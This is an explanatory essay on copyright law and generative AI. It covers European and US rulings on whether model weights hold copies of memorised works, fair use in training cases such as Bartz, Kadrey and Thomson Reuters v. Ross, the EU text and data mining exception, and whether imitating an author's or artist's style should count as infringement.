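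### Two rulings on the weights

If the weights contain a copy of a work, the developer may have infringed by creating the model, even if nobody prompts it to produce that work. Two European cases tested this idea on different models with very different evidence.

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Munich Regional Court I | High Court, London |
| Date | 11 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
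| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs |
| Claim about the model | Memorising the lyrics reproduced them | The model was an imported "infringing copy" |
| Finding about the weights | They contained the lyrics | They never contained or stored copies |
| Appeal | Munich Higher Regional Court | Court of Appeal |

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over well-known songs including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*). ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple questions. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds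 GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was satisfied that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It did not matter that nobody could identify the weights that held a particular line. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage stating that the probabilities of memorised tokens were often close to 100%. Small differences near 100% greatly affect how often a model reproduces a whole verse. If every token in a 100-token verse has a probability of 99%, the model will write the whole verse correctly about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time if each token has a probability of 99.9%.

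OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made while assembling the training data, but not lyrics that remained in the finished model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI must also disclose information and pay damages in an amount still to be decided. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT's attribution of altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. The judgment was not yet binding when Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* discussed it, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending on appeal. Härting was surprised that the judges had not referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

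By the end of its trial, Getty, which licenses photographs, had accepted that there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK, and had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. Its remaining claim was for secondary infringement, under rules that also apply to importing pirated goods. Getty had to show that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

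Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This argument did not require Getty's photographs to still be inside the model. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so a set of weights can qualify. But according to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she rejected the rest of the argument because, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored infringing copies of Getty's works. Getty won only on some trade mark points about old outputs that had reproduced its watermarks.

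The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA could show the judges lyrics that the models had reproduced almost word for word, while Getty had dropped its claims about outputs and relied on how Stability had made the model. A court could consistently hold that GPT-4o contains "Atemlos" and that nobody has shown that Stable Diffusion contains Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper likewise note that the English court considered a different model, medium and set of evidence.

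Still, the Munich court asked whether people could get the work back out of the model, whereas the English judge emphasised how the model holds information. She noted that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of training images. That is a fair description of Stable Diffusion in general, but researchers have extracted near-identical copies of a few training images from an early version. The judge's reasoning seems to allow a claim by someone who can prove that a model contains a particular photograph.

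Getty's appeal may not settle that point. It concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", and Getty argues that the term does not require an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The judge who granted permission to appeal said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and has not yet given judgment. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy without containing any of the works it trained on. That would go further than the Munich ruling.

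Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to memorisation that was only a side effect of training, and that this undermines the purpose of the exception for data mining. The objection is stronger for stray fragments than for the songs in this case, because OpenAI's chatbot was giving the lyrics to anyone who asked, even if OpenAI had not meant to memorise them.

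### What American courts might do

No American court has decided whether a model contains copies of the works it memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a transitory period. Lemley and Cooper point out that, because of a drafting mistake, the definition read literally covers only copies made with the author's permission, so no pirated copy could infringe. Courts have ignored the mistake, but it is one reason Lemley and Cooper doubt that the wording alone can settle whether a model contains copies.

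Lemley and Cooper look at how other technologies store works. A compressed photograph is a copy even if some detail is missing, because opening the file produces the same picture every time. Microsoft Word can also produce *Hamlet*, but only if somebody types it in, so nobody would call Word a copy of the play. Some video games generate new planets at random when a player arrives, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would treat those planets as already present in the game. Whether a model is a copy therefore depends largely on how much of the work the user has to supply and how reliably the model produces the rest.

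By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B very probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, because it writes out the book with very little prompting and produces the same text each time. *Sandman Slim* is at the other extreme. Meta trained the model on it, but when Lemley and Cooper's team gave the model the opening sentences, it wrote a different story about the same characters. In their view, the model contains no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense, at least none that current methods can detect.

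The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only occasionally. Suppose a prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a memorised passage. Someone who runs it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once, among hundreds of other continuations. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the passage is already in the model, every other possible continuation must be too, and the model would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They suggest it makes more sense to say that the model holds ingredients and creates each text from them when prompted, since "a collection of ingredients is not an end product".

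They see the weakness in this argument. Each of the other continuations might have a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorised passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. A program that searches for the most probable continuation, instead of choosing tokens at random, may then find the passage on its first attempt. If such a program can reliably retrieve a work, they would treat that work the same way as the Harry Potter novel. But then whether a model is an infringing copy depends partly on the search software, and a better extraction method could make it one even if its weights stay the same.

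Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy, and it also creates practical problems. Every download of an open-weight model would make another copy of each work inside it. Developers who share their weights could therefore owe more than companies that keep them private, although Lemley and Cooper see no reason to think open models are more harmful. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but removing one book from a trained model is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Developers also can't easily find out which works they would need to license. Testing about 0.1% of the books in Books3 took Cooper's team more than a year of GPU time.

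A developer could still defend itself by arguing that a copy nobody can practically access is too trivial to count, much as courts have sometimes excused an artwork that appears briefly in the background of a film. That would extend the existing rule, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study finding that such arguments usually fail. The developer could also argue that the copy inside the model is fair use. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law that covers only copies that reach people, so that a developer would be liable for infringing outputs but not for copies in the weights that are never output. They are wary of asking Congress for such a law, because lobbying could make the law worse.

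### The case for treating memorisation as copying

Rights holders and their allies argue that a model can contain a copy of a work even if the copy is hard to extract. The U.S. Copyright Office considers weights to be fixed in a tangible medium, so any work they contain is fixed as well. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this. But Daniel Gervais and three co-authors have also argued that weights can be copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles.

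The argument has some force because copyright covers making copies as well as distributing them. A pirated film on a locked hard drive is a copy even if nobody watches it. American courts have generally rejected the theory that a copy must communicate something to people, so Lemley and Cooper think their preferred rule would require changing the law or reading it differently. Safeguards don't help the developer much either. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing a novel leaves the novel in the weights, so it affects the chance of an infringing output more than whether the model itself is a copy.

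The choice between these views matters most for works like *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of the novel but would realistically output only a small part of it. On the broad view, all of the memorised text is a copy. Lemley and Cooper can reasonably reply that the passages hardest to extract are not copies, because fixation under the statute requires that a work can be perceived or reproduced, and in practice nobody could do either with those passages. That reply does not cover the first Harry Potter novel, for which an American developer would probably have to rely on fair use.

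## Is it lawful to train on protected works, and does imitation change the answer?

To train a model, a developer downloads or scans works, cleans up the files and runs them through the network, and each step can make a new copy. Training on protected works therefore needs a legal justification, even if the finished model retains nothing of a work and never outputs any of it. In the United States that justification is fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training.

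A model's outputs can affect whether the copying done to train it was lawful, even though that copying ends before the model produces anything. The first fair use factor concerns the purpose of the copying and the fourth its effect on the market, and for a generative model both depend a good deal on the outputs.

### Transformative purpose after *Warhol*

Under the first factor, American courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or different character instead of just replacing the original. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parodist has to borrow from a song to mock it, and few people would buy the parody in place of the original. In later cases, some lower courts treated almost any new meaning or message as transformative.

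The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and *Vanity Fair* later paid her $400 to let an artist use the photograph as a reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration, along with a series of other Prince portraits based on the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on a cover, and Goldsmith was paid nothing.

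The foundation argued that Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into an icon, which gave the picture a new meaning. The Court held that this was not enough, because Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince used to illustrate magazine stories about him, and the foundation's use was commercial. As Jenner & Block explain, courts must weigh the commercial nature of a use against how far its purpose differs from the original's.

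The Court ruled only on the 2016 licence, not on whether Warhol had infringed by making the pictures or whether a museum could show them. Using the same picture might be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. By the same logic, copying a set of songs might be fair when a developer is building a program that identifies songs, but unfair when it is building one that writes them.

*Warhol* also shows how much depends on the way a court describes the purpose of the copying. A developer and a novelist can describe the same model differently and both be right. The developer might say that it copies novels to measure statistical relationships between words, which is nothing like a novelist's purpose. The novelist might reply that the developer copies novels to sell a machine that writes novels.

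### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on language models trained on books. Both found the training to be fair use, but they disagreed about what could have made it unfair.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and date | William Alsup, 23 June 2025 | Vince Chhabria, 25 June 2025 |
| Model | Claude | Llama |
| Source of the books | Pirate libraries, and printed books bought and scanned | Pirate libraries |
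| Copying in outputs | None alleged | No more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book |
| Purpose of training | "Exceedingly transformative" | "Highly transformative" |
| Competition from generated works | Not a harm that copyright recognises | Possibly a decisive harm, but not proved |
| Result | Training fair, but not the pirated library | Training fair on the evidence presented |

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It also bought millions of printed ones, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that this scanning was fair use because Anthropic had only replaced a copy it owned with a more convenient one. He also held that training on the books was fair use, comparing the model to a reader who learns from books to write something different. But he treated keeping a permanent library of pirated books as a separate use, and held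 that a later plan to train on some of them did not excuse it.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement did not release claims about outputs, and because of it, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

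The ruling is more generous to developers than it first appears, because it treats copies stored in a model's weights as much less important than copies that reach users. The authors contended that Claude's models had kept compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed this was true for the sake of argument. He still found the training fair, because Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. He wrote that the case would be different if it had.

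In *Kadrey*, thirteen writers sued Meta, including Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it was for, so the piracy mattered less in his analysis than in Alsup's. There was also little evidence that Llama reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to extract text.

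That finding depended on who had sued. If J. K. Rowling had sued instead of Kadrey, the court would have seen very different evidence about the same training run, because Llama 3.1 70B memorised the first Harry Potter novel but very little of *Sandman Slim*. Chhabria stressed that his ruling was narrow. It affected only thirteen authors because the case was not a class action, and he wrote that it did not show Meta's training to be lawful, only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments".

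### Does competition count if nothing is copied?

Chhabria thought the authors should have argued market dilution, which means that a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals even if none of them copies anything. He thought this argument would often defeat fair use, though its strength would vary with the kind of work. He doubted that generated books would much affect sales by famous novelists, but he thought they could badly hurt sales of ordinary romance or spy novels and might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

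Suppose readers buy a million spy novels a year, spread evenly over 2,000 titles, so each sells 500 copies. A language model then makes it very cheap to write more. The generated novels copy no passages, but they take 30% of sales, and the average human-written title drops to 350 copies.

Alsup would not count any of those 150 lost sales. In *Bartz* he compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He reasoned that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. Chhabria criticised this comparison in his own opinion two days later, because schoolchildren can't produce countless competing books in a fraction of the time a person would need.

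Alsup's principle has long had support in copyright law. If a novelist reads every spy thriller in the library and then writes a better one, the other thriller writers lose sales but have no claim. But the novelist normally hasn't made unlicensed copies of those books, as the developer has, and section 107 requires courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market. Chhabria therefore answers that courts can ignore competition in general and still count it when someone makes copies in order to compete.

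Even if a court accepts dilution in principle, it has to work out how much of the loss comes from the copying. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have taken 25% of spy novel sales instead of 30%, training on the unlicensed novels would account for only 25 of the 150 lost sales per title. Chhabria listed this kind of comparison among the things the plaintiffs had failed to address. Plaintiffs do not have to show that one particular book made a difference, since courts ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. But they need evidence that unlicensed books as a group make the model a better competitor, and that will be hard to get while developers disclose so little about their training data.

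The U.S. Copyright Office had already endorsed the dilution theory in May 2025 in a pre-publication report on generative AI training, though the report does not bind courts. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but read the fourth factor as covering any effect on the potential market. It also said that imitating a creator's style could affect that creator's market even when no output was substantially similar to a particular work.

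The Office's treatment of purpose may prove more useful, because it put training on a scale according to what the developer does with the model. The scale runs from models built for research or for closed systems that can't produce substitutes for the works to models built to produce outputs substantially similar to their training data. The Office placed training on a particular kind of work to make more of it for the same audience between these ends, and thought it was at best modestly transformative. It also counted safeguards that prevent infringing outputs in the developer's favor.

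If courts accept dilution, successful imitation becomes a legal risk in itself. A music generator that closely matches its training distribution will produce songs that suit the same playlists, and the closer the match, the more sales it can take from the musicians whose work it trained on. Under Alsup's approach, those lost sales would not matter as long as the songs copied nothing protected. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the dilution theory as unsettled after the first appeals court ruling on AI training.

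### Clean outputs did not save Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. The company's AI had never shown users any text from the works it was trained on.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law in an opinion. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with relevant passages from about ten million opinions, which are free of copyright. A contractor wrote around 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answers were usually the passages that Westlaw had linked to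 those headnotes.

In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, decided that a jury should hear the case. He changed his mind before the trial and ruled for Thomson Reuters, finding that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use (Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). The Third Circuit agreed, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026).

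Ross argued first that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be original. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court disagreed because Westlaw's editors had to choose which point of law to cover, how much background to include and how to state it briefly. Those choices showed the minimal creative spark that *Feist* requires. The court did not decide whether a headnote that merely repeats a judge's words would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes merely repeated them.

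*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to works, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would amount to protecting the idea. The objection has some force for a one-sentence statement of a legal rule. It is much less likely to help a developer that trains on novels or paintings, because their ideas can be expressed in many ways.

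On fair use, Ross relied on the fact that its outputs contained no headnotes. The court allowed that using headnotes to train a program was arguably a slightly different use from showing them to lawyers. But Westlaw used them to help people find relevant law, and so did Ross, which made its use "minimally transformative", at best. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes how the other arguments went:

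- Google had scanned whole libraries lawfully, but its book search served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. Ross hoped that law firms would drop Westlaw, and some did.
- Courts had let software companies copy code when they needed to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".
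- The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross.
- Ross had taken less than a tenth of a percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but each headnote was a complete work, and Ross had taken more than it needed.
- The effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's AI "was not a generative AI", because it created no new expression, and called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to make this point, but that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. Kevin Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, gives the group's view of the ruling in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson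 Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

They have reason to be encouraged, because the court considered what the finished product was for, not just the technical purpose of training. That reasoning would apply most directly to a generator trained on one kind of work to produce more of it, such as the music generator above. It applies less easily to a general chatbot, which may be trained on novels but used mostly to write emails and computer code. Developers of generative models can also argue necessity more convincingly than Ross could, since most modern prose has no free substitute.

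Mills reports that the court held training not to be fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. The court summarised its decision more narrowly, as based on direct competition for a highly similar purpose. Mills's account is closer to Bibas's 2025 ruling, in which he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data as well as to Westlaw's existing market (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

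Copying in an output doesn't always defeat fair use either. Earlier in 2026, the Third Circuit refused to make the company UpCodes take down technical standards that had become part of the law. Reed Smith explain that the court agreed UpCodes would probably win on fair use, even though the company was publishing the standards themselves. Whether an output contains protected words is important evidence about purpose and market harm, but a court still has to decide what people use the output for.

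### The arguments in *In re OpenAI*

The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft can win on fair use without a trial. Unlike *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, these combined lawsuits include claims that the models produced text too similar to the plaintiffs' works.

The defendants argue that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases about new technology. They rely on the Google book-scanning decision, on cases that allowed search engines to show thumbnail images, and on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let Google reuse parts of the Java programming language in its Android phone software. They also cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Technology companies say their systems study works to learn to create new content, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling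 Against One-Time Competitor* (2025).

In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance argues that training has no transformative purpose, that *Warhol* undermined many of the older decisions, and that knowingly using pirated works should weigh heavily against the defendants. Older technologies such as search engines point people towards a work, while a chatbot may give them something to read instead. This difference matters most when a chatbot summarises or repeats a news article, and least for the many outputs unrelated to any plaintiff's work.

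The Copyright Alliance also points to a growing market in licences for AI training. OpenAI made deals with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer in 2023, and the *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. If developers can pay for training data, copyright owners lose money when developers take it for free.

Both Alsup and Chhabria rejected the lost-fee argument in 2025. Chhabria called it circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use requires permission, which is what a fair use case has to decide. But in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which concerned a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, New York's federal appeals court counted lost licence fees because a workable way to buy licences already existed. Stein, unlike the California judges, has to follow that decision, so the plaintiffs in New York may be able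 to win on market harm without proving dilution. The argument would apply whatever the model's outputs were like, since the owner loses the fee when the model is trained.

### The European exception

European Union law has no general fair use defence, but the 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital works to find information such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access, including companies, mine works unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

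A European developer therefore has to show that it had lawful access to the works and checked for reservations, while an American one has to defend the purpose of its use and the effect on the market. If Article 4 covers generative training, training a model requires the same permission whether the model closely imitates its data or departs from it. A photographer who has reserved the right can object in either case, but otherwise may be unable to object to the training at all.

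A model's outputs could still affect whether the directive's exceptions apply. The exceptions apply only where they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests, and an owner could argue that large numbers of competing works do both. The Munich ruling against OpenAI suggests another limit, since the court would not apply the exception to lyrics the model had memorised.

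Besides its questions about the chatbot's answers, the Hungarian court in *Like Company v. Google* asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 covers generative training at all. Copyright owners can argue that lawmakers, who agreed the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, never meant it to cover machines that produce competing works. Developers can reply that training fits the definition of text and data mining because a model learns patterns and correlations from text. They can add that the AI Act treats training as covered, since it requires model providers to respect reservations under Article 4.

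## Should imitating a style count as taking something?

Copyright protects Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, but not his short, flat sentences or his plain vocabulary. Liang and Lu show what this allows with a passage by ChatGPT in which a woman and a boy cross a bridge. The passage appears nowhere in *The Road*, but any reader of the novel would recognise whom it imitates. Anyone can use the idea of a boy on a bleak journey, and the rest of the resemblance is style, the manner that many of an author's works share.

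A right in a style would reach much further than a right in a book. McCarthy's heirs could object to novels that share no sentence, character or plot with his. Courts would have to decide which parts of his style were his own and which came from earlier writers. When nobody owns a style, other people can develop a new way of writing or painting into a school or a genre. The person who started it is also protected from claims by earlier artists, since they almost certainly borrowed from somebody else.

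### What the artists object to

The artists' strongest argument is that style could be left unprotected because it was hard to imitate. A human imitator needs talent and years of practice, and can then paint only so many pictures, while someone using an image generator only has to put the artist's name in a prompt.

Suppose an illustrator charges $500 for a book cover. A publisher types her name into a generator and has 20 covers in a few minutes. None repeats anything specific from her pictures, so she has no claim over them. But the publisher wanted a new subject in her style rather than one of her existing pictures, and new work in that style is most of what she sells. Liang and Lu describe scholars who argue that imitation this accurate and on this scale weakens the original reason for leaving style unprotected.

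The publisher could always have hired a cheaper illustrator to imitate her, and that would have been lawful too, so the artists' case depends on a difference of degree. The case could still hold, because lawmakers often regulate an activity only once it becomes cheap enough to do harm, but the size of the harm matters.

### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The main American case about style is a proposed class action that the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists brought in January 2023. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing website DeviantArt. According to Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, they complained that users could generate images "in the style of" a named artist, but conceded that no output was likely to closely match a particular training image. That concession left them without an ordinary claim of substantial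 similarity.

They argued instead that Stable Diffusion was a "21st-century collage tool" and that all its outputs were derivative works. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims in October 2023 but let them try again. He doubted that the theory could succeed without some showing of substantial similarity, according to an extract from his order in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick rejects “21st century collage tool” theory of Sarah Anderson’s lawsuit* (2023). He also noted that the artists had alleged elsewhere that outputs were close enough to their styles to pass as fakes.

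In August 2024, Orrick's second order, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), let the copyright claims proceed, including a revised claim that the model contains copies of the artists' works. The artists had shown that Midjourney produced pictures similar to theirs when they used their own names as prompts. Midjourney replied that the pictures might share only unprotected elements. Orrick accepted the examples as support for the claim that the artists' works were in the training data and that the model could recreate protected parts of them. He did not treat imitating a style as infringement in itself.

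Five of the artists also sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists and promoted it as showing styles the product could produce. The five artists argue that this falsely implied their endorsement. They also make a claim over trade dress, a distinctive look that tells buyers who made a product. They say the component that links words to images works as a database of such looks, which users search by typing an artist's name.

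If the artists won on trade dress, they would have the nearest thing in American law to a right in an artist's style. Orrick let the claim go forward, although he acknowledged a treatise reporting that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for style. He also wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". Each artist will have to prove that a particular combination of elements identifies that artist to buyers. Winning on endorsement would do less, because a company could avoid liability by no longer using artists' names in its advertising.

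The artists amended their complaint for the third time in early 2026, adding proposed classes and covering a broader set of training data (MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026)). In September, Judge Orrick postponed until 29 September 2027 the hearing on whether the case can be a class action and whether either side can win without a trial. There is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and the Lanham Act claims continue against Midjourney.

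A newer case may test the boundary between style and expression sooner. EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI and others over about 104,000 photographs of cars. In a motion of 12 October 2026, Stability argued that EVOX was using its claim about outputs to try to protect a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)). This argument is hard to assess because those choices may be most of what a product photographer contributes to a picture of someone else's car. The court has scheduled a hearing for January 2027.

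### Can a model imitate an author well enough to compete?

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well language models imitate literary authors. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of each author's style.

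The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers and models were imitating.

Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers acted as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online acted as general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI, and one below 1 means they favoured the human writer.

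| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Tuned models, style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Tuned models, quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The experts strongly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, but preferred the tuned models to the human writers. General readers thought even the prompted models wrote better than the humans, though they saw no significant difference in style.

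The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. Experts chose the tuned model's passage for style 74% of the time, which gives odds of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Dividing that by the human writer's odds, 0.26/0.74, gives the study's odds ratio of about 8. On quality, experts chose the tuned model 58% of the time and general readers chose it 70% of the time.

Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 the writers would charge for a novel of that length. The $81 does not include the human work of turning raw text into a publishable book. Tuning on more of an author's writing made little difference to the results, so an author with only a few books may be as easy to imitate as a prolific one.

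The human passages in the study were also imitations, so the results show that a tuned model can beat a trained writer at sounding like Han Kang, not that readers would choose the model over Han Kang herself. Each tuned model supplied only one passage, and general readers agreed very little with one another. Nobody had to buy a book or finish one, and nobody knew that a machine had written half the passages. However, the models date from 2024, so current ones may imitate authors better.

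It is also unclear whether the passages imitated only style, because the instructions described in detail what happened in the author's original passage. The researchers checked that the tuned models had not repeated wording from the training books, but that check would not detect a passage that followed the original scene event by event.

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, accept that copyright does not protect style and base their legal argument on the copies that developers make in training. They conclude that tuning a model on one author's books to emulate that author should not be fair use, because the outputs compete with the author's own work. They think a general model has a stronger defence, but suggest requiring it to refuse to imitate individual authors except in parody. This would give authors some protection from imitation without giving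 them a right in style, but it would not help against a model whose developer had a licence for the books or never copied them.

### A test based on dependence

Under Liang and Lu's proposal, an output would infringe any work it depends on, even if the two look nothing alike.

They represent each work as a point in a space, so that similar works lie close together. A generator, g, takes a collection of works, C, and returns the set g(C) of everything it can make from them. It must have three properties:

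- **Preservation:** it can reproduce every work in the collection.
- **Monotonicity:** adding works to the collection never reduces what it can make.
- **Idempotence:** running it again on everything it can make produces nothing further.

The permissible set contains every output that the generator could still make after losing any one work:

p(C) = ⋂ g(C \ {c}), over every work c in C

Here C \ {c} is the collection without the work c, and ⋂ means that an output must belong to all of the resulting sets.

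The simplest case has one dimension, such as a scale from sparse to ornate prose. Suppose there are five works, at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10, and the generator can make any blend of them, so it can make anything from 1 to 10. The table shows what happens when the developer leaves out one work.

| Work left out | What the generator can still make |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 10 |
| 2, 4 or 7 | 1 to 10 |
| 10 | 1 to 7 |

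The permissible set is [2, 7], or five-ninths of the range, because only these outputs remain possible whichever work is removed. Anything below 2 depends on the work at 1, and anything above 7 depends on the work at 10. An output at 8.5, halfway between the works at 7 and 10, infringes the work at 10 without closely resembling it.

Liang and Lu then prove that, as people create more works, the permissible share of what the generator can make approaches 100% if creation is light-tailed, meaning that extreme works are very rare and new ones extend the range only gradually. The result also requires that the generator can blend works and that slightly shrinking the collection only slightly shrinks its range. The share grows because, with so many works, there is nearly always another way to reach the same output.

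If creation is heavy-tailed, some works land far beyond everything before them, and a substantial share of outputs can continue to depend on a single work. Heavy and light tails differ in the gap between the two most extreme works, measured by distance from the ordinary in one direction. If distances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which is light-tailed, the expected gap is always 1. The most extreme work lies on average about 7.5 from the ordinary among 1,000 works and about 14.4 among a million, so the gap shrinks from about 13% of that distance to 7%. If distances follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, which is heavy-tailed, the gap averages a third of the most extreme work's distance, however many works there are.

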